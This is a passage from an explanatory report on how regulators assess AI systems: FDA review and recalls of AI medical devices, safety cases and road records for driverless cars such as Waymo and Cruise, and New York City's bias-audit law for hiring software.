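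One of the FDA's examples is a monitor for intensive care. As Healthcare Dive describes it, the software uses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen to detect when a patient is becoming unstable, and then sounds an alarm. Too many false alarms are dangerous because staff start to ignore them. The plan lets the maker retrain the model on more data from real use to reduce false alarms. The new version passes if it gives significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity drops by no more than a limit the maker set beforehand, called a "non-inferiority margin". The maker then updates the label and tells users, without filing a new application.

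Whether a new version passes depends on both the margin and the number of episodes in the test. Suppose the margin is two percentage points and the maker runs the old and new versions on the same recordings. If both versions detect the same number of episodes of instability but disagree on 5% of the episodes, the standard error of the difference in sensitivity is √(0.05/*n*), where *n* is the number of episodes. The maker then needs about 480 episodes to rule out a loss of more than two points with a 95% interval. With 100 episodes, the interval extends more than four points either way, so the new version fails even though it detected as many episodes as the old one.

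Small losses can also add up. If each of five updates lowers sensitivity by one point, every update could pass a sufficiently large test against the version before it, and the monitor would end up five points less sensitive than the one the FDA reviewed. Also comparing each update with the original version would prevent this.

According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the maker needs a new submission if a change is not in the plan, cannot be made using the plan's methods, or does not meet the plan's pass marks. For the monitor, the maker would need one to use a new kind of sensor that the plan doesn't mention, or to claim that the software can predict instability before it begins. The maker also cannot release a retrained version under the plan if it gives fewer false alarms but misses too many real episodes.

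Under such a plan, the FDA approves a method of making changes and relies on the maker to apply it honestly. Delegated review can fail at this point, as it did with Boeing's late change to MCAS. But the maker must commit to the test and the pass mark before seeing the new model's results.

### What recalls show

Recalls are the easiest failures to count, but the word is misleading because a recall in the United States can mean a software fix or a corrected label as well as the removal of a product.

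Lee and colleagues checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of the devices. The makers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. About 43% of the events occurred within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Some devices had many events, however, and only 3.4% of the 950 devices had a recall in their first year.

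After adjusting for medical specialty, year of clearance and type of company, the researchers also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for other devices (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from other companies (2.4 to 14.6).

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which makers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a reported clinical study (13 of 505) and 7.8% for those without one (17 of 218). It was 7.2% for the other 180 devices, for which the public documents did not make clear whether there had been a study.

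This threefold difference mostly disappeared when the researchers accounted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device that combined software with hardware and had no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study (95% interval 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (1.6% to 16.8%). For devices whose study information was missing, the risk of recall at any given time was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues count this as evidence of higher risk because they require only an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1, which is a lenient standard.

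Hardware explains part of the difference. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, so their odds ratio may partly reflect hardware failures. Lin and colleagues describe recalls for a weak battery, a probe handle that could crack, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. The recalls for software faults include some for slow start-up and lost data. A trial of the AI's accuracy would have prevented few of these recalls.

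A low recall rate does not show that a device is accurate, because someone has to notice a fault and report it. That is more likely for a widely used product from a large company with a complaints department. A program that misses one cancer in five may never be recalled, since each missed cancer looks like an ordinary late diagnosis. The two studies give some support to the view that untested devices fail more often, but neither can show that a clinical study would have prevented the failures. To find that out, researchers would need to know the cause of each recall and how many patients each device had been used on.

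### New powers or fewer reviews

Critics disagree about whether the current system is too strict or too lenient. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, recommended that the FDA identify the new legal powers it needs to oversee AI devices. Congress later ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new authority to oversee the devices' performance and safety after release. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective evaluation, or issuing clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second option would let useful products reach patients early while still forcing the maker to collect evidence.

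Others think the FDA's existing powers are sufficient and want it to use its discretion to review less. The agency can exempt a type of class II device from 510(k), and it had considered exempting several types of AI radiology software. Makers of exempt devices would still have to report adverse events and run a quality system. The FDA has also updated its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises doctors, taking what the Congressional Research Service calls a "somewhat deregulatory approach".

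Whether an exemption is safe depends largely on how quickly someone would notice a bad device. If hospitals routinely measured the accuracy of their AI, a light check before release might be enough for familiar products, but few hospitals can do this now. On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment, due by 1 December, on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the questions also covered generative AI, and that the FDA did not intend the request to set new expectations for makers. The FDA thereby acknowledged that the methods for detecting a fall in accuracy are not settled, which weakens the case for removing the check before release.

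### Generative AI

In September 2026, Mesko counted no devices on the FDA's list that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. The closest may be a chest X-ray program that gained 510(k) clearance that month. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, describes it as reportedly one of the first such products derived from a foundation model, or general-purpose model. The program still finds and locates abnormalities on an X-ray, so an assessor can count its hits and misses as with any other detector.

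A medical chatbot is harder to assess because a patient can ask it anything, it may answer the same question differently each time, and its mistakes can sound convincing. The limits of its intended purpose are therefore unclear, and so is the range of cases a test should cover. In March 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients. This designation speeds up the FDA's dealings with the manufacturer but does not authorise the product's sale.

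On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It would rate each function by how independently the function acts, from giving information to acting with no supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. A program that explains a leaflet would need less evidence than one that changes an insulin dose.

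For review before release, *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) mainly proposes treating the device somewhat like a trainee doctor. The device would first take benchmark tests of clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. The maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. It could use records of real patients, actors portraying a standard set of symptoms, a prospective study, or "shadow deployment", in which the program runs alongside normal care but nobody acts on its answers.

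Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, considers these methods reasonable but notes that the FDA does not discuss how to state what a program with varied outputs must do. The pass mark should follow from that statement. Without it, a benchmark score of 92% has no clear meaning, since the other 8% could be spelling mistakes or recommendations of fatal doses.

The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The agency would also need a credible way to remove a product from the market when monitoring revealed problems. The FDA left open whether its existing powers are enough for the approaches it described.

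Many of these devices will run on a model from another company, which may update it at any time. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, reports that the FDA would hold the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product. Model developers could voluntarily file technical information with the FDA, and device makers could refer to it with permission. But filing does not oblige the developer to keep the old version running, so the device maker's contract would need to require it.

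*GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, compared the comments after more than 500 had arrived. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for the devices' safety, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales in principle but warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products and deter investment.

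As of December 2026, makers of generative AI devices have the discussion paper but no guidance specific to them. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices in 2019 and authorised early change control plans from 2020, years before it issued guidance on those plans. If generative AI follows the same course, the first few authorisations will in effect set the standard, and other makers will be able to read it only in the public summaries of those authorisations.

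## Driverless cars: safety cases and evidence from the road

The IDx-DR trial could measure accuracy with 819 people because nearly a quarter of them had the disease. Road deaths are far rarer. Americans drive about 90 million miles for each death, so no company can drive enough before release to show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. What a government checks instead depends largely on how it already regulated ordinary cars.

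### Type approval and self-certification

Under type approval, which the EU, the UK and Japan use, the maker submits a vehicle design to a public authority before sale. The authority, or a testing body it has designated, examines the documents, tests sample vehicles and issues a certificate. The maker may then sell every car it builds to that design.

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, does not approve cars in advance. It buys some cars and tests them, investigates defects and can order recalls. The federal standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, not driving skill. An ordinary car fitted with sensors and a computer can therefore meet every standard even if the computer drives badly. The standards are a bigger obstacle for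 cars without a steering wheel, because many standards assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* on this problem describes a review of 81 standards.

Some states also require their own permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public service, and another state agency decides who may carry paying passengers. When the first robotaxi companies applied for public-service permits, they had to state their operating conditions, summarise their tests and certify that they considered the cars safe. The DMV reviewed the paperwork but did not test how the cars drove.

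On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless cars, with the same requirements under two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in the 1958 treaty accept one another's approvals, while those in the 1998 treaty, which include the United States, China and Canada, do not. According to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the 1958 treaty's version, UN Regulation No. 185, takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. As of December 2026 it is not yet in force, but it should be by the end of January. The EU has had its own type-approval rule since 2022, for driverless vehicles that keep to a set area, a fixed route or a car park.

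The United States voted for the 1998 version, but the vote does not bind American car makers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on the draft says that each country should start its own process of adopting some or all of the text, or explain in writing why it can't. In May, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, noted that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. NHTSA has since begun updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN working papers. Companies do have to report crashes to NHTSA, according to the agency's application to renew that requirement for three years.

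### Why test drives cannot prove safety

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of causing a death in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied this rule in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

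After twelve years of testing, the company would know only that its car was probably no worse than the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or asleep. To estimate the car's death rate to within 20%, it would need to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The test miles must also resemble the planned service. The software will have changed many times in twelve years, so much of the record would come from versions that no longer exist.

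### A safety case, claim by claim

The UN rules therefore require the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" rather than setting a mileage. They also set no single performance figure, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes of the draft. Makers must explain how they apply the "competent and careful" standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a July 2026 proposal that would not rank any method of applying it above another.

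The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) similarly defines unreasonable risk as a risk higher than that of a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service, and leaves the maker to set its own acceptance criteria. The suggested criterion, given in a footnote, is one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/*n* rule, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death to show directly that its vehicles meet this criterion.

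The maker instead submits a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence meant to show that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-testing company HORIBA MIRA, adds that the argument has to explain why the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the claims.

The maker of an imaginary robotaxi might claim that, in daylight and dry weather on streets with a 25 mph limit, the car avoids hitting a pedestrian who steps out between parked vehicles whenever a competent and careful driver would. To support this claim, the maker would argue that the car slows down beside parked vehicles, detects the pedestrian quickly, brakes hard, and can still do all this if a sensor fails.

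| Step in the argument | Evidence | What an assessor might object to |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows to 20 mph beside parked vehicles | Speed logs from road tests | Few of the logged streets had tall vans, which hide more |
| It starts braking within 0.3 seconds of the person appearing | Recordings of people stepping out, kept separate from the training data | Hardly any of the people were small children |
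| It brakes at 8 metres per second squared | Track tests with dummies | The tyres were new |
| It does the same with a failed sensor | Tests in which engineers disconnected each sensor in turn | A dirty sensor may mislead the car more than a dead one |

At 20 mph this car travels 2.7 metres before it brakes and 5 metres while braking, so it stops in 7.7 metres. At 25 mph it needs 11.2 metres. If a person appears 9 metres ahead, the car can stop in time at 20 mph but not at 25. Avoiding a collision therefore depends on the first step of the argument, so the assessor should check the speed logs most closely.

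The claim also depends on how the maker models the human driver. If the maker assumes that a careful driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, that driver needs more than 18 metres to stop from 20 mph. Hitting a pedestrian who steps out closer than that then counts as unavoidable, so the robotaxi could hit every such pedestrian without violating the claim. The same car would fail if the modelled driver were more alert. The difficulty of meeting the "competent and careful" standard therefore depends mostly on a model that the maker supplies.

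Safety cases have a poor record when nobody challenges them. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed serious hazards. A maker writes a safety case to support a conclusion it has already reached, so the method works only if the assessor has the time and expertise to look for what is missing.

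The UN rules require the maker to have a safety management system as well as the document. This system sets out how the company finds hazards, who may stop a release and how it learns from incidents, and an auditor checks it. Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation* that tests must combine simulation, closed tracks and public roads, and that none of these is sufficient alone. After release, the maker monitors the cars and reports safety-related incidents and failures. The cars also record data for investigators. Under the EU's rule, they log collisions, emergency manoeuvres and system failures, along with the software version running at the time.

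Parts of the scheme are unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in the UN text have no matching instructions for assessing them. Guidance to help authorities apply the text consistently went to a UN session in November, and its drafters hoped for adoption in March 2027. Japan has asked for work on systems in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Such a model may have no separate detection step to test, so a maker could not fill in the second row of the table above, and investigators may struggle to find out why a car crashed. A working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

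### What simulation adds

A car may drive for years before a child runs into the road dangerously close to it. In a simulator, engineers can create this situation immediately and vary the child's speed, the light and the parked cars thousands of times. They can also test every new version of the software in the same situations.

To turn the results into a crash rate, they need to know how often each situation arises. If situation *i* occurs *f*ᵢ times per mile and the car crashes in a share *q*ᵢ of such cases, then

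crashes per mile = *f*₁*q*₁ + *f*₂*q*₂ + *f*₃*q*₃ + …

If people step out dangerously close once in 200,000 miles and the simulated car hits 4 in every 1,000 of them, there will be two collisions per 100 million miles, a rate that a test fleet would take years to measure. The simulator supplies only the collision probabilities, the *q*s. The frequencies of each situation, the *f*s, come from real driving, and the sum leaves out any situation that nobody has thought of.

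The simulator also needs checking. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists simulation tools among the methods that manufacturers must show to be credible. The obvious way to check a simulator is to run the same manoeuvres in it and on a track, then compare the results against tolerances the engineers set beforehand. Stopping distances are fairly easy to match. Glare on a wet road is harder, and other people's behaviour is probably hardest, since any system looks good when simulated drivers and pedestrians are more considerate than real ones.

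Running more simulations does not correct errors in the simulator itself. If the simulated car detects pedestrians 0.2 seconds earlier than the real one would, then at 25 mph it has over two metres more in which to stop. Every run contains this error, so a million runs would make the result very precise without removing the error.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has now driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's calculation required, but mostly after release. It reports 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crash rate with the average for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

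On that measure, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off (357 fewer). The figures imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and about 78 airbag crashes instead of 435. Chance alone can't explain the gap in serious crashes, even though 3 is a small count. The 95% interval around that count runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and if the human benchmark is right, even 8.8 crashes would be a reduction of about 85%.

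Waymo did this analysis itself, choosing the benchmark and supplying the mileage, though outsiders can check its crashes against the reports it must send to NHTSA. Waymo employees also wrote a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, which found 85% fewer serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead of crash reports and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury over 25 million miles.

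Human crash rates are hard to use as a benchmark because people don't report many minor crashes and because the comparison has to cover similar streets and hours. Waymo has described its benchmarks as covering surface streets, so they should not be applied to motorways. But a benchmark would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly 20 to erase the difference in serious crashes. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the same cities, though another company's robotaxi would need its own record.

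Deaths are still too rare to show whether driverless cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. At the 2016 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the driverless rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the same as the average driver's rate. The record does include deaths if every crash involving a driverless car is counted. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and someone died. Counting two such deaths would raise the upper bound to 2.3. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes country roads and motorways.

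Data from a single city are even more limited. Waymo (2026) reported no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers. Human drivers with that average would have none about 30% of the time, so this result alone is very weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. Data on any small group, such as wheelchair users or children near schools, have the same limitation.

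### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

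The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials complained that Cruise had not told them about the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a bad connection, without pointing out what it showed. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software and later admitted to filing a false report with NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

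California's approval process had covered Cruise's operating conditions, its summary of its tests and its own statement that the cars were safe. The state had not tested how the car behaved after a collision, let alone with a person trapped beneath it. Type approval might not have done better. Under the EU's rule, a vehicle should aim to stop after an accident and then carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre" to reach a safe, stationary state, which is roughly what the Cruise car was attempting. A European assessor would have caught the fault only if the list of situations to test had included a trapped pedestrian.

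Because Cruise needed a permit, the state could withdraw it, and took 22 days to do so. An audit of Cruise's safety management system might also have examined how the company reported accidents. Cruise lost its permits as much because of that reporting as because of its software.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to count 19 times that Waymo cars had driven past a stopped bus since the start of the school year. Five were in November, after Waymo had told the district about a fix. In December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles for a software update it had already installed in November. The district continued to report violations, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety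 Board opened an investigation.

No public authority had tested how these cars behaved near school buses. The federal standards do not cover this behavior, and Texas did not yet require a state permit for driverless cars. Waymo itself had decided that its cars were ready. NHTSA did not test the fix before Waymo installed it, because in a recall the manufacturer devises the remedy. The regulator can investigate if the remedy fails.

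Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed the school bus problem, because passing a bus without hitting a child does not count as a crash. Near misses give earlier warning than crashes. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested near-miss measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The summary gives scores for two measures, and the better one was distance to the vehicle ahead. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it could be used to pick out the crash about 88% of the time. But this measure would miss a car passing a stopped school bus on a clear road, because the car can still be a safe distance from any vehicle ahead. To find this fault before release, someone has to know the school bus law and stage the scene with the lights, the stop arm and several lanes of traffic.

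The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off school buses, but Waymo declined. The district had no permit it could suspend, and Texas law bars cities from regulating driverless cars.

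## Hiring software: New York City's required bias audits

New York City requires a yearly count of how often hiring software selects applicants of each sex and race. This evidence is much narrower than a robotaxi's safety case, which has to cover many ways the car could hurt someone. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's law is a use-specific standard that applies in every industry.

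### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers must publish a summary of the audit results on their websites. They must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the tool, that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but this law does not require employers to offer one.

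The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation. A program that ranks CVs can be covered even if a person makes the final choice. The law does not cover programs that only transcribe interviews or those that search for people who haven't applied. The city's rules further limit coverage to cases where the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

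The auditor must not have helped develop the tool or hold a financial interest in the employer or vendor, though one of them normally pays for the audit. The city does not approve or accredit auditors. The auditor does not have to decide whether the tool passes or fails, so the result is strictly an evaluation rather than a certificate.

The auditor doesn't have to examine the data the tool learned from or how the vendor trained it. The required test leaves out age and disability, and it doesn't measure whether the people selected are good at the job, so a tool that picked applicants at random would do very well. Repeating the audit each year provides some monitoring, since the auditor normally uses records of the tool's real decisions, but it is weak. The employer has nothing to report between audits, and the rules don't say how large a software update must be to require a new one. *From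 Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules don't specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it.

### The impact ratio

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool selects, and then compares it with the highest rate:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

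If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. In US employment practice, the "four-fifths rule" treats a ratio below 0.8, such as this one, as evidence that a selection method may be discriminatory. The rule comes from federal guidelines and is not the legal test for discrimination. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

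Local Law 144 does not require a tool to meet a minimum impact ratio, whether 0.8 or any other figure. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Under this law, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

The ratio can also look reassuring when a tool selects most applicants. If it selects 95% of men and 85% of women, the ratio is 0.89, well above four-fifths, even though the tool rejects women three times as often as men.

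### How one tool can produce different ratios

An audit may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for dissimilar jobs. Suppose that at one small company the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. At a larger company it selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 50% and 47.5%, so both companies can publish a ratio of 0.95. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

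Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website. Several employers seemed to have posted results from the same underlying analysis.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to infer it, for example with software. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they assumed that all *x* applicants with missing information belonged to the group in question. If the tool selected *s* of that group's *n* known applicants, its true selection rate then lies between

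*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

In the city's example of a CV-screening tool, 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants were selected, which gives a ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants had an unknown race or sex. If all of them were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. By this method, 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recognise that the assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would fall to 28%.

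Small groups make the ratio unstable even when no information is missing. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

√((1 − *p*₁)/(*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)/(*n*₂*p*₂))

where the *p*s are the two selection rates and the *n*s are the numbers of applicants. With selection rates of 40% and 30% and 100 applicants in each group, the 95% interval around 0.75 runs from about 0.51 to 1.10. With 10,000 in each, it runs from 0.72 to 0.78. The city doesn't require auditors to publish such intervals.

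The "culture fit" example includes four men and four women who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Three of the men and two of the women scored above the median, and this difference of one person gives the men a ratio of 1.00 and the women a ratio of 0.67.

Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they publish the group's size and selection rate. This exemption depends on the group's share of the data when it should depend on its size. Four people are 2.4% of the 168 applicants in the city's example, so the auditor must calculate a nearly meaningless ratio for them. In a pool of 200,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 3,000, which is large enough for a fairly precise estimate.

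For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses, so it can miss a disparity at that cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the audit's ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men and 6 are women, the ratio at the employer's cut-off is 0.43.

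When an auditor has too few real records, they may use test data, for which the city sets no requirements. About 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. In some of these, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so those audits can't provide any information about the tool.

### How many employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students searched each employer's website and its pages on two job sites for up to 30 minutes, as a determined applicant might. After the researchers checked the students' evidence and wrote to the employers, the final count was 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) had posted a notice.

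The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. It also included employers already known to have published an audit, which would tend to raise the count. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used a covered tool. Outsiders cannot find out which ones did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that have visibly complied but not those that have failed to. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

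In one collection of published audits, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues examined a larger, later collection and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two findings are compatible because an audit that uses all the city's categories and their combinations contains 23 ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 puts the audit in the 53%. But the published audits are probably not typical. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

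The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% of the calls did not reach the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

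The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review missed those that had published nothing, which were the most likely to be ignoring the law.

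### Why compliance was low

The definition of a covered tool is narrow and depends on how the employer uses the tool. A program is covered if a company gives its score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, but not if all three count equally, unless the company also uses the score to overrule other conclusions. So two applicants can be screened by the same software at different companies, and only one of them has a right to a notice.

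Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they have good reasons to decide that it doesn't. The largest fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a full year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the applicant's case. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone, but rejected applicants can still sue. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may see publishing a poor result as riskier than breaking the city's law.

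Enforcement has relied on complaints, which suits this law badly because an applicant who never receives a notice usually has no way of knowing that a program scored the application. Wright and colleagues thought the department had no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits, report that the department agreed to carry out 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, use the city's technical experts and check that audits take place every year. But it declined to look systematically for violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate fully the ones the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The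 second reason is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations.

The department has since become generally more aggressive. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The compliance figures all predate these changes.

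### The case for a narrow audit

Before Local Law 144, the public had almost no information about how hiring software treated different groups. The law produced more than a hundred audits that used broadly the same measure, and outsiders could check the arithmetic and find the random scores and repeated results. The audits are more informative about demographic groups than the public summaries for AI medical devices, which rarely gave demographic details of the patients.

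The audit is simple enough for a small employer to afford, and it can expose a large disparity without access to the vendor's code. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers measure results and ask whether they need these tools. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even without enforcement.

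No one knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. An employer that stops using the software goes back to human recruiters, who may be more biased, and the law doesn't require bias figures for them.

Several of the law's faults would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the city for publication in one place, which would stop them from quietly replacing old results. Wright and colleagues would define covered tools by their purpose, much as EU law does when it lists hiring among its high-risk uses. Employers could then no longer avoid the audit by changing how much weight they give a score. A minimum impact ratio would be harder to justify while small groups and missing data can change the ratio so much.

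## Chatbots in China: numerical tests before a public launch

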